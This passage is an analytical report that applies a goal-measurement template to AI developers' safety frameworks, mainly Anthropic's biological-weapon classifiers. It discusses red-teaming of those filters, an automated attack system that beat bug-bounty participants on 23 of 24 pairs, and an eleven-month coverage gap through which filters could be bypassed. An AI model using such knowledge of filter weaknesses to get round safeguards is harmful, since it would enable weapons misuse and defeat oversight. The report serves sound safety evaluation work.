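| Constraints | Filled: safeguards may be loosened, on conditions, if a rival releases a similar model without them | Undefined: measures must be "proportionate", balancing safety with innovation | Undefined: the safety margin must suit the risk |
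| Relations | Filled: security controls at OpenAI's High standard | Filled: security at Google's level 2+ | Filled: the Code's duties on risk analysis, safeguards and security |

OpenAI's text fits the template best, filling seven of its eight fields. The missing field is magnitude, which matters most for measurement. None of the three texts gives a figure for it.

The Code leaves fields open because it is a rule about how companies should write their goals, and their own frameworks are meant to supply the magnitudes. OpenAI and Google have both signed it, but their frameworks use words like "sufficiently" and "acceptable" instead of magnitudes. The Code does require risk tiers to be measurable, and the AI Office could object if it finds that a company's tiers are not.

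OpenAI has also made it harder to decide which text counts. In May 2026, it published the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) to explain how its practices line up with California's law and the EU Code. This second document describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of OpenAI's approach, but states that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently. A regulator could therefore be enforcing one definition while OpenAI's safety staff work with another.

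### What the texts leave out

OpenAI's definition of severe harm does not fill the magnitude field because, like SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, it gives figures for the harm but not for its probability. A model that creates a 1 in 100 chance per year of killing thousands of people poses a risk of severe harm, and so does one that creates a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. The first risk is 10,000 times larger, but "sufficiently minimize" does not specify how low the probability must be to satisfy OpenAI.

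The threshold has the same problem. Suppose 2 out of 100 novices complete a laboratory task with 2021 tools and 6 out of 100 complete it with a model's help. The success rate has tripled, but it has risen by only four percentage points. One member of staff could call this meaningful and another could call it minor without either contradicting the framework. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 revision, objects that the threshold could be about enabling 0.01% of novices or 100% of them. If 10,000 novices tried to make a weapon, the first reading would mean one success and the second 10,000.

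Google describes levels of harm in words. Version 3.1 added a lower level for CBRN weapons, which a model reaches when it creates a "material risk" of attacks causing "significant but not severe harm". This places significant harm below severe harm but doesn't specify how large either one is.

Both companies name a baseline for their thresholds, but neither framework gives a measured value for it. Google would need to know how much harm to expect from cyber attacks in a world without generative AI, which gets harder to estimate as the time before generative AI becomes more distant. OpenAI's baseline of 2021 tools is easier to recreate in a trial because researchers can keep AI away from a control group, although the participants may already have learned from AI.

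The companies also judge their safeguards against a second baseline, which changes with other developers' models and safeguards. Google considers what other public models can do and how well they are protected. If a rival's model is equally capable and has few safeguards, Google reasons, its own release probably adds little risk. OpenAI may also adjust its safeguards in that situation, but only if it rigorously confirms the facts, finds no meaningful increase in overall risk, announces the change, and remains more protective than the rival.

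In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) warn that comparisons with competitors could lead companies to weaken their standards collectively. If five companies each release a dangerous model, each can point to the other four and argue that its own contribution is small, even though all five models are on the market.

The companies differ most over who decides. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a delegate then decides, a board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. This arrangement is not very independent, since OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and can act without consulting it, but outsiders at least know who makes the decision. Google refers only to an "appropriate governance function", and its governance section is a single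 paragraph, which an outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls "thin".

Naming the person or committee that accepts the risk matters for measurement as well as accountability, because every GQM measurement goal has to specify a viewpoint. A head of security might want to know the worst thing testers got a model to do, while a product manager might want to know how often the filters block innocent users. Until Google names who accepts the risk, evaluators have to guess which of these questions to answer.

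All three commitments tie their deadlines to events instead of dates. This makes sense for a promise about releases, since a safeguard has to be ready when the model is. It works less well after release, because attackers keep finding new ways around safeguards. Both companies promise to review their frameworks at least once a year, but neither sets a schedule for retesting the safeguards on a model already in use. Developers can set dates for some safety work, as Anthropic does in its roadmap of safety goals.

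The remaining gap is in the object field. OpenAI's and Google's promises apply only to models that have reached a certain level, so the company has to measure a model before anyone knows whether the promise applies to it. OpenAI faced this problem in August 2026 with Astra, a model it was still developing. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the higher of its two levels, for cybersecurity. Twenty-five days later, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level.

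If a model reaches Critical, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. During those 25 days, OpenAI paused much of its work on Astra and continued the rest under tighter controls. An auditor would have struggled to mark the commitment as kept or broken, because the framework doesn't settle whether a model that may have reached Critical counts as having reached it, or whether the new controls met a Critical standard. OpenAI does deserve credit for reacting quickly and telling the public. It has since released two models that it rates Critical for cybersecurity, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

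### Goals of avoidance and conditional goals

The template works best for improvement goals. ABC could learn from each year's accounts by comparing profit with the previous year's. If profit had risen by 6% instead of the targeted 10%, its managers would have known that they had made partial progress.

No AI-assisted attack has killed thousands of people, so a company that commits to preventing one has no past rate to reduce. Years without such an attack are weak evidence that its safeguards work, and the goal has no natural end date. The top-level measure can clearly show only that the company has failed, after the attack has happened.

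GQM+Strategies can handle part of this, because it also allows maintenance goals, such as keeping risk under control. An AI developer could write one for its biological safeguards: in every month that the model is on sale, fewer than 1 in 1,000 expert attempts to get dangerous instructions from it should succeed. That goal has a magnitude and a timeframe, and the developer can test it. If the true success rate were 1 in 1,000, there would be about a 5% chance that 3,000 independent attempts would all fail. If all 3,000 do fail, that is fairly strong evidence that the true rate is lower.

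The figure of 1 in 1,000 is invented, and defending it would be the hard part. The developer would have to assume that the testers are about as skilled and persistent as real attackers, and that a success rate below 1 in 1,000 keeps the chance of mass death low enough. These assumptions serve the same purpose as the assumption that complaints track customer satisfaction, but the consequences of being wrong would be far worse. Still, readers could see and dispute them, which is hard to do with a word like "sufficiently".

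Conditional goals are also awkward because the template has no field for a condition. The table puts the condition in the object field, where it is easy to overlook. This matters because a developer with poor tests would never find a dangerous model, so it would never be required to apply a safeguard and would have a perfect record of meeting the goal.

Splitting the commitment into two goals solves this. One is to find out whether the model has reached the threshold, and the other is to have the safeguards ready if it has. The first goal needs its own measure of success, and OpenAI wants its capability tests to have "high precision and high recall". Precision is the share of flagged models that are past the threshold, and recall is the share of models past the threshold that the tests flag. A developer who wants to avoid a catastrophe should care most about recall, since a missed model is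 released without the extra safeguards.

"High" is also undefined, and putting a number on it would be difficult. To estimate recall, OpenAI would need a set of models known to be past the threshold, so that it could count how many the tests identify. Few such models exist, and even some that the company treats as dangerous can't be used to measure how often the tests miss, because it isn't certain that they are past the threshold. When OpenAI launched its ChatGPT agent, for example, it activated the safeguards for High biological capability while stating that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice in the way the threshold describes.

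OpenAI has part of an interpretation model for this first goal. Its automated tests have "indicative thresholds", scores that staff choose in advance as signs that a model may have reached a level. If a model stays below them, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it lacks the capability. If it exceeds them, the group can ask for deeper research or conclude that it has reached the level. But the group also weighs all the other evidence, including how sound the tests were, and the framework doesn't list the scores. Google has similar "alert thresholds", set a little below its capability levels, which it doesn't list either.

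### How reviewers have graded the commitments

Stelling and colleagues, who work or have worked at the research organisation SaferAI, graded the safety frameworks of twelve companies in a December 2025 study. They used 65 criteria, most of which concern whether a framework describes a particular practice, and based them on risk management in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0%, if the framework never mentions the practice, to 100%, if it describes the practice to the highest possible standard. A firm promise scores higher than a statement that the company "may consider" doing something. The criteria have different weights and fall into four groups, which count equally towards the total.

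Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best provision that any of the twelve companies had written for each criterion. It would score 54%, three times the median.

| Part of the framework | Median | Best provisions combined |
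|---|---|---|
| Risk governance: who decides, who checks, what becomes public | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment: safeguards, security and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification: which risks the company looks for, and how | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation: how much risk is too much, and how to measure it | 17% | 39% |

The last row is closest to the magnitude field. The researchers wanted each company to state the most risk it would accept, as a probability and a severity, and then choose measurable signs of danger and matching measurable standards for its safeguards. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Even the best provisions combined reach only 39% here, so companies have few good examples to copy.

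The 54% figure is encouraging because each of those provisions already exists in some company's framework, but it doesn't prove that one company could adopt them all at reasonable cost. The researchers acknowledge that the low totals partly reflect a demanding standard, because aviation and nuclear power had decades to develop their practices. The scores also depend on judgement, although two further researchers checked them and the team published its reasons for all 780. The researchers disclosed that SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, which came third with 24%, but this is still a reason to treat that score with some care.

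The grades are also for older versions of the companies' documents. Stelling and colleagues assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and finished before Google published version 3.1 of its framework.

In 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models before release and protecting their weights. Nine more companies joined later. In a second study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues turned the commitments into a detailed scoring rubric and graded all sixteen companies on their publicly disclosed behaviour. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and the average was a little over 50%. For protecting model weights, the average was only 17% and eleven companies scored zero, so the other five must have averaged about 54%.

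A zero here means that the researchers found no qualifying public evidence. The company might have done nothing, or it might guard its weights well but not publish how because the details could help a thief. Wang and colleagues could not distinguish these cases using public documents, so they recommend that companies disclose how they meet their commitments in a way that others can verify.

OpenAI's scores of 33% in one study and 83% in the other are compatible because Stelling and colleagues compared a document with a demanding standard for managing risk, while Wang and colleagues compared public disclosures with promises that were often easy to keep. Neither group measured whether OpenAI's models are safe. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company could score well for defining a capability threshold and still set it too high to catch a dangerous model. It could also ignore what it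 wrote. They cite xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card even though its framework had promised to share evaluation results.

Even so, grades like these help answer the narrower question of whether anyone can check a commitment. A low score for defining acceptable risk is good evidence that an outsider can't tell from the framework how much risk the company would accept, but poor evidence that the company's models are more dangerous than a competitor's.

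### Should developers be more precise?

There are reasonable arguments for vague wording. Google and Microsoft both point to the immaturity of the science, and Google expects its assessments to involve some subjective analysis. A precise threshold can easily be wrong. If a developer promised extra safeguards for any model scoring above 60% on a set of biology questions, a model might pass that mark by memorising the answers. Another might score 50% and still be good at guiding a novice through the practical steps that the questions leave out. The developer would also have a reason to aim for 59%. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop working once people treat it as a target.

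OpenAI's history supports this defence. The company used to judge safeguards by adding them to a model and rerunning the capability tests, but in 2025 it abandoned that approach as "flawed". A binding pass mark on those tests would have tied it to a method it no longer trusted. Google says that nobody can always anticipate which safeguards will suit models beyond the current frontier, so it may choose the specific measures only when a model reaches the level.

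However, a vague commitment still needs a number, because somebody has to decide whether a result is too high. Without a published figure, they can decide after seeing the result, with a finished model ready for release. Outsiders also can't notice when standards slip. Stelling and colleagues found revisions that made commitments weaker or less specific with no clear justification, and they observe that an explicit limit on risk makes any weakening visible.

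xAI shows how this works. An early draft of its framework contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for cybersecurity, and the final framework, published that August, no longer contained them. The thresholds may have been badly chosen, and xAI may have had good reasons to drop them. But anyone who kept the draft could see what had changed and ask why. Nobody could have asked that question about a promise to keep risk "acceptable".

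OpenAI can also be precise. One of its tests for Critical AI self-improvement is whether a model causes a generation's worth of progress in one fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. This test specifies a magnitude and a baseline, and Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research is numerical too. However, OpenAI could confirm that a model had met the test only after progress had run at five times its 2024 speed for months. OpenAI calls this test a lagging indicator and pairs it with an earlier but far less precise warning sign, a "superhuman research-scientist agent".

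A developer could also publish an uncertain figure by labelling it as an assumption, as GQM+Strategies allows. Its framework could state a provisional limit, give the reasons for it and set a date for reconsidering it. This would not prevent gaming, and publishing too much detail about biological tests could help people who intend harm. But it would commit the developer to an interpretation of the results before they came in.

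Immature science is a much better reason for leaving a number out of a commitment than for not saying who makes the decision. Google could identify its governance function without any advance in measurement, and OpenAI has already published who decides. The SaferAI grades fit this distinction. Companies could gain the most by copying one another on governance, where the best provisions reach 75% and the median is only 20%. On measuring and limiting risk, even the best provisions leave most of the work undone.

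## What does a complete chain from commitment to indicator look like?

Anthropic has published enough about its protections against chemical and biological weapons for an outsider to build a grid that runs from the top goal down to a measured result. The result comes from the company's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals, with target dates, for security, safeguards, alignment and policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has one section on the Roadmap and another on Risk Reports, in which the company assesses the dangers its models pose.

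The goals below come from Anthropic's documents. Anthropic doesn't present its plans as a grid, so the links between those goals, the measurement goals, and most of the metrics and rules for interpreting them are a reconstruction. Anthropic's staff might draw the grid differently.

### Three goals and the strategies that join them

The top goal is to keep Anthropic's models from helping anyone make chemical or biological weapons. One context factor is that its strongest models could give such help without safeguards. Anthropic treats Mythos 5, which it offers only to selected organisations, as able to assist with known kinds of these weapons, and thinks that without safeguards it could "significantly uplift" well-resourced groups. A second context factor is that dangerous and legitimate biology often look alike. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* gives the example of captopril,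 a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A model that refused to discuss toxins would be less useful to scientists doing such work.

Anthropic's main strategy is to filter its models' inputs and outputs with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that recognise and block dangerous content. To support these filters, Anthropic manually vets the users it exempts from them, runs a bug bounty that pays outsiders for reporting weaknesses, and hires firms to watch forums and black markets for signs that someone has bypassed the filters.

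Choosing to filter creates a second goal, which is to make the filters hard to bypass. In the October version of the Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) promises protection at least as robust as its first generation of filters, Constitutional Classifiers, and hopes to withstand "persistent attempts" at misuse. Its strategy for this goal is to keep looking for weaknesses and fixing them.

That strategy leads to the third goal. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) preserves the original wording, dated 19 February 2026. The company promised to establish an internal method of red-teaming (attacking its own system to find weaknesses) that would match or exceed the collective ability of the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty by 1 January 2027. To judge this, Anthropic would report on whether its own findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than theirs.

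The eight-field template shows how much more definite the goals become towards the bottom.

| Field | Top goal | Filter goal | Red-teaming goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | Prevent | Maintain | Establish |
| Focus | Serious help with chemical or biological weapons | Resistance to persistent misuse | Ability to find weaknesses in the filters |
| Object | Anthropic's models, wherever people use them | The filters on those models | An internal testing method |
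| Magnitude | None given | At least as robust as the first Constitutional Classifiers | At least equal to all bounty participants together |
| Timeframe | Continuous | Continuous | By 1 January 2027 |
| Scope | The whole company | The Roadmap's "Safeguards" area | The same |
| Constraints | Legitimate research must go on | Attackers adapt | A research problem with unpredictable progress |
| Relations | Protecting the weights from theft | Access controls; threat intelligence | The filter goal; due before AI can automate the work of large research teams |

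The red-teaming goal fills the magnitude field and has a calendar date, which the OpenAI, Google and EU commitments all lacked. It also came with a test for whether Anthropic had met it, and Anthropic expressed "moderate confidence" that it would.

Anthropic could give a magnitude because it chose a relative one. Nobody knows how many weaknesses the filters have, so nobody could check a promise to find 90% of them. Checking a promise to do at least as well as a known group of people doesn't require that total. But Anthropic partly controls the benchmark, since the size of the rewards presumably affects who takes part and how hard they try. The scope field is also weaker than it looks, because the public Roadmap assigns the goal to an area of work without naming anyone responsible for it.

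### What to measure at each level

Each goal needs a measurement goal in GQM's five parts:

- **Top goal:** analyse the use of Anthropic's models (object) to evaluate (purpose) how much serious help with weapons they have given (focus), from the viewpoint of the executives who accept the risk, on every channel through which people reach the models (context).
- **Filter goal:** analyse the filters to evaluate their coverage and resistance to attack, from the viewpoint of the team that runs them, on all models that could give such help.
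- **Red-teaming goal:** analyse the internal testing method to compare its findings with those of the bounty participants, from the viewpoint of whoever decides how to test a new filter, on the filters in use at the time.

The questions and metrics follow from these. Only the bounty comparison and the standard set by the first Constitutional Classifiers are Anthropic's own.

| Goal | Question | Metric | Reading |
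|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Has anyone obtained serious help? | Cases that investigators confirm | One case means failure; none is weak evidence of success |
| Top | How much could a model help without filters? | Difference in success between people who have an unfiltered model and people who don't | The larger it is, the more depends on the filters |
| Filter | Do filters work everywhere they should? | Exchanges that a filter could have blocked, as a share of all exchanges that need one | Anything below 100% needs an explanation |
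| Filter | How well do they resist attack? | Share of expert attempts that succeed; hours of work before the first success | No worse than the first Constitutional Classifiers under the same attack |
| Filter | Do they leave ordinary science alone? | Share of legitimate biology questions that they block | Below a limit that Anthropic sets beforehand |
| Filter | Does Anthropic repair what testers find? | Days from discovery to repair | Below a limit that Anthropic sets beforehand |
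| Red-teaming | Does the internal method find as much as the participants? | Wins, ties and losses on the same tasks | Met if the findings are more substantial overall |
| Red-teaming | Is it fast enough to be useful? | Hours to a result | Shorter than the time between new filters |

The question about ordinary science is needed because resistance to attack is easy to achieve if it is the only goal. A filter that blocked every message about viruses would resist most attackers, but biologists would stop using the model.

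### The assumptions between the levels

Good filters serve the top goal only if several things are true:

- People who want help with weapons reach the models through channels where the filters work.
- The users whom Anthropic exempts from the filters don't misuse the models, and nobody steals the weights.
- The filters can tell a dangerous request from a harmless one, even when someone disguises it.
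- The little that gets through, such as a single short exchange, gives no serious help.

Good red-teaming serves the filter goal only if some further assumptions hold:

- The weaknesses that testers find are much like the ones that real attackers would find.
- The questions in the tests are representative of the dangerous questions that people might ask.
- Anthropic repairs what the testers find, without creating new weaknesses in the process.

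Some of these assumptions are already in dispute. Anthropic acknowledges that sophisticated actors exploit the resemblance between harmful and ordinary research. The assumption about short exchanges matters a great deal to the company's assessment of biological risk, but Zvi (2026) doubts it in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report. A group might lack only one piece of knowledge, which a single good answer could supply.

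With the assumptions written down, the readings at different levels can be combined into one interpretation model, for any period in which the models are in use:

- If investigators confirm that a model gave someone serious help, the top goal has failed. The next step is to check whether a filter covered that exchange.
  - If no filter covered it, Anthropic did not carry out its strategy there, and the filters themselves may be sound.
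  - If a filter covered it, the filter was too weak. Either the testers missed the weakness, or they found it and nobody repaired it in time.
- If investigators confirm no such case, the next step is to check coverage across all the traffic.
  - If some of the traffic had no filter, the lack of cases is no evidence that the strategy works there.
  - If the filters covered everything and resisted expert attack, the results fit the strategy, as far as the assumptions hold.

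### What the comparison found

Anthropic completed the red-teaming goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, and announced this on 19 October. It had built an automated system and compared it with the bounties the company ran on its biological weapons filters between 20 April and 11 September. The system and the human participants attempted the same 8 bounty questions against the same 3 generations of filters, giving 24 question-filter pairs. For each pair, Anthropic compared the system's result with the best human submission. The system did better on 23 pairs and tied on the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

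The comparison was demanding because the system had to beat the best person in each pair, not the average one. Luck is unlikely to explain the result. The 24 pairs are not independent, since a question that suits the system on one generation of filters probably suits it on the next. But even counting only the 8 questions, a system evenly matched with the best participants would come out ahead on all of them about once in 256 tries.

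The timing adds some credibility, because Anthropic could not have chosen the goal to suit the result. The goal was worded two months before the first of these bounties, and it was still on the public Roadmap, with its deadline, that Anthropic (2026) issued on 5 May while the bounties were running. However, Anthropic chose the details of the comparison later, or at least had not published them in February.

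Because of those details, the evidence doesn't fully cover the goal. The goal was about chemical and biological weapons, but the comparison covered only biological ones. The method may work just as well for chemical weapons, but that is an assumption. The comparison also judged each pair by its best result, while the goal was about what people find collectively. If participants found five different weaknesses and the system found a single weakness more serious than any of those, the system would win that pair, even though the participants would have given Anthropic more to fix.

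A count of wins also doesn't show whether the system found one weakness that worked on all eight questions or eight narrow ones. The difference matters because Anthropic's bounty offers substantial rewards for "universal" weaknesses, which work across many questions. Anthropic also didn't explain in its announcement how it scored submissions, or whether the system's builders had already seen the participants' work. It plans to publish a longer account, which may answer these questions. For now, outsiders have to take Anthropic's word for the result, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the Roadmap and the Risk Reports still rely largely on self-reporting.

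None of this makes it likely that the system is worse than the participants at finding weaknesses in the biological filters. The system had 23 wins and no losses, so any sensible scoring rule would probably favour it. Its speed is also useful, because Anthropic can have a changed filter attacked within two days instead of waiting months for a bounty to finish.

### Reading the result upward

The result is much harder to interpret one level up. A better tester finds more weaknesses, so success at the red-teaming goal can show that the filters are weaker than expected. Winning a pair presumably means getting further past the filter. If so, the filter was weaker in 23 pairs than the best human attempt had suggested, and anyone relying on the bounties alone would have overestimated its strength.

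The number of wins also can't show whether the filters are improving. Suppose each attack gets a score out of 100 for how much dangerous information it obtains. The best participant scores 40 and the system scores 60 against an old filter, then they score 4 and 6 against a new one. The system wins both times, so the count is the same even though the new filter lets through only a tenth as much.

The system could still become a good way to measure filters. If Anthropic ran it for the same number of hours on every generation, the change in its score would be an indicator of how well the filters resist attack. Running it on the first Constitutional Classifiers would also test the promise to stay at least as robust as those classifiers. Anthropic already has results for three generations on the same eight questions, so it may have most of the data for the first comparison, but its announcement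 contains only the wins and the times.

Even that indicator would measure resistance to only one kind of tester. Anthropic wants its red-teaming to keep it ahead of state-sponsored groups with large teams, and beating bounty participants is only a step towards this. Zvi reads the August Risk Report as showing that the UK's AI Security Institute is much better at finding new weaknesses than Anthropic's other sources, so the bounty was probably not the strongest benchmark available. Zvi also doubts that the institute is near the limit of what attackers could do. Anthropic acknowledges this uncertainty in the Roadmap, where it promises to maintain the rigour of its protections but says it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers".

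The red-teaming comparison is an even less direct measure of the top goal, because the risk of misuse depends on factors it did not measure: how many people try, how skilled they are, whether they choose Anthropic's models, and whether the answers they get would help them in a laboratory.

There is some direct evidence at this level. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes misuse by state-sponsored groups, criminals, spyware vendors and others. According to WDBO's coverage (2026), the cases came to light between December 2025 and August 2026 and include attempts to use the models for research that could have led to biological weapons. Only one case involved Anthropic's most capable models, the Fable and Mythos classes, which is mildly reassuring. In that case, someone used a model's output to train another model. However, Anthropic selected the cases as notable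 examples, so they are not a count of all misuse, and even a full count would include only the misuse the company had detected.

### Eleven months without filters

Part of Anthropic's strategy was not working while it was setting these goals. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a gap that the company disclosed in its Risk Report of 14 August 2026. From May 2025 until April 2026, the biological filters did not protect the platforms where outside contractors rate and chat with Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated roughly 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of the vendors had no screening that could stop even the less sophisticated attackers Anthropic worries about.

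Nobody noticed the gap earlier partly because the setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the records of what the filters would have flagged. The gap had been open for about nine months when Anthropic wrote its red-teaming goal in February 2026. The Risk Report it published that month did not treat these platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic has since revised its February judgement of the risk from very low to low.

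After finding the gap, Anthropic had one of its models search the stored conversations, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and another 378 came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations were potentially dual-use. The review supports Anthropic's view that the gap very probably did no harm, but less firmly than the totals suggest. Finding no problem in 30 transcripts doesn't rule out problems in as many as one in ten of the 378, and the search could find only what the model classified as dangerous.

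Anthropic also concluded that the discovery implied an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Another problem on the same platforms was that a few contractors obtained access to models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, which ran there without the biological filters for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes.

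A grid that measured only whether the top goal was met would have missed the problem. Anthropic knew of no serious misuse on the contractor platforms, so the goal appeared to be met, but no filter had contributed to that result. The same would happen at ABC if profit rose without the new functions.

The red-teaming system would not have found the gap either, because it only attacks filters that are running. It could beat every human participant on every question while millions of exchanges went unfiltered. Zvi makes the related point that if someone claims to have got past the filters, there is a good chance they went around them rather than through them.

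A filter's coverage can matter more than its accuracy. Suppose, using invented figures, that people send 100,000 requests for help with weapons, 99% of them reach a working filter, and the filter misses 1 in 1,000. About 1,000 requests bypass the filter and it misses another 99, so roughly 1,100 get an answer. Improving the filter so that it misses only 1 in 10,000 reduces this to about 1,010. Raising coverage to 99.9% instead reduces it to about 200. Coverage matters even more if attackers know where the gap is, which this example assumes they don't.

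The Next Web reports that the filters did not run on this traffic, while ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes traffic that ran without blocking filters and with the recording of flags switched off. If the filters ran but could not block anything, a metric that counted the exchanges they processed would have shown full coverage for all eleven months. Counting flags would not have revealed the problem either, because a count of zero could also mean that nobody misused the platform.

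The metric in the grid therefore counts exchanges that a filter could have blocked. The total used for comparison must come from outside the filters' own records, such as from a count of every answer the models produce, so that it includes platforms that were overlooked. Anthropic could check the figure by sending harmless test messages that the filters should block through each platform every day. In May 2025, the first day's test messages on the contractor platforms would have gone unblocked. No goal in the published version of the October Roadmap sets a target for this kind of coverage.

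## What happened when Anthropic had to measure whether AI had doubled its pace of progress?

Anthropic's policy sets a numerical threshold for automated research, but not for how often its weapons filters may fail. The company reaches the research threshold when AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. During 2026, Anthropic and the evaluation group METR both tried to find out whether that had happened. They had years of test scores but still disagreed about how to describe the result.

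The threshold exists because AI that speeds up AI research could make every other danger arrive sooner. If the pace of progress doubled, a company that expected to have two years to prepare for a dangerous capability would have only one.

### The wording in force

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, sets a threshold for AI systems that can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as energy, weapons development and AI. For now Anthropic assesses only AI research, where it thinks its models are probably strongest and progress is easier to judge.

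There are two ways to reach the threshold. One is for Anthropic's models to become able to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which requires all of the following:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress in AI's overall capabilities at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI.
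- That progress must also be twice as fast as the fastest rate Anthropic has observed without such help, over at least three generations of models.
- It must be plausible that the doubling is substantially due to automated research or engineering, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
- The trend, if it continues, must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

A footnote explains that doubling the pace means making two ordinary years' progress in one. If a developer's computing power for training and the efficiency of its algorithms each triple in an ordinary year, its effective compute grows 9-fold. At double the pace, its effective compute would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year.

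### Four definitions in fourteen months

The policy has had a threshold for AI research since version 2.0, in October 2024, and version 2.1 split it in two. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set the lower threshold at the ability to do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, and the upper one at a doubling of the pace of AI progress. Anthropic estimated that the effective compute of leading models had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024: 4.2-fold from computing power, 2.8-fold from better algorithms and 3-fold from improvements made after training. Two years of growth at that rate come to roughly 1,000-fold, so that much growth within one year would have crossed the upper threshold.

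The factor of two has survived every revision since, but Anthropic has changed what has to double.

| Version | What has to double | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2, May 2025 | Yearly growth in the effective compute of the world's most capable model | The average from early 2018 to early 2024 |
| 3.0, February 2026 | The yearly progress that a single model could bring about | Progress from 2018 to 2024 |
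| 3.1, April 2026 | The rate of progress in AI's overall capabilities | The rate expected without significant help from AI |
| 3.4, July 2026 | The same | That rate, and also the fastest sustained rate observed without such help |

Under version 2.2, another company's model could have crossed the threshold. The version Anthropic adopted in February instead based the threshold on what one model was capable of, which nobody can observe directly. In April, Anthropic switched to the actual or expected rate of progress, compared with the rate in an imagined world without AI assistance.

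The July revision made the threshold harder to reach. Suppose good ideas are running out, so that progress would have slowed to 0.7 times its old speed without AI but runs at 1.5 times that speed with it. Progress is then 2.1 times as fast as it would be without AI, which is enough under version 3.1. It is not enough under version 3.4, because progress is only 1.5 times as fast as before. Anthropic justified the change by arguing that the threshold should mark the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI improves AI at an increasing pace. If AI merely offsets a slowdown, progress may well stay steady. The argument is sensible, but Anthropic made the change five weeks before reporting on whether it had crossed the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the revision near the front. In the policy's changelog, Anthropic concedes that the threshold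 "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### What Anthropic could measure

The most familiar indicator is the task test, in which evaluators give a model research or engineering problems and score its work. Version 2.2 used these tests to rule out that a model had reached the thresholds, because a model that could not do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours was presumably far from automating research. This reasoning works only while models fail the tests. By August, according to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's best task tests had saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the top for the tests to tell them apart. A high score does not show that a model has crossed the threshold, because finishing set tasks is only part of running a research programme. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*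 that METR has had similar trouble with public models.

A capability index is closer to what the threshold describes. Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI, combines many benchmarks into a single score. When models' scores are plotted against their dates, a steeper line means faster progress, though it cannot show why progress sped up. If equal steps on the index represent equal multiples of effective compute, a slope twice as steep is a doubling in the policy's sense.

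Anthropic also asks its staff how much AI helps them, but this measures their impression of their own work, which is several steps away from the progress of AI as a whole. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how large the difference might be. In the policy's example, to reach an 81-fold increase while computing power still grows 3-fold, a developer must improve its algorithms 27-fold, which is three ordinary years of algorithmic progress in one.

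Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple model in which labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, and algorithmic progress rises with the square root of their product. Tripling that progress with the same computing power therefore takes nine times the labour. Each new idea is also harder to find than the last, so Cotra roughly estimates that AI must multiply researchers' labour about tenfold to keep overall progress at double speed. By the same arithmetic, doubling everyone's labour would speed up overall progress by only about 20%.

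Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12-fold, surprisingly close to this estimate. The match is suggestive, but Cotra calls the tenfold figure very uncertain, and people often misjudge how much a tool helps them. Counting output can also mislead. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each contributed 8 times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but warns that this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

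### February to August

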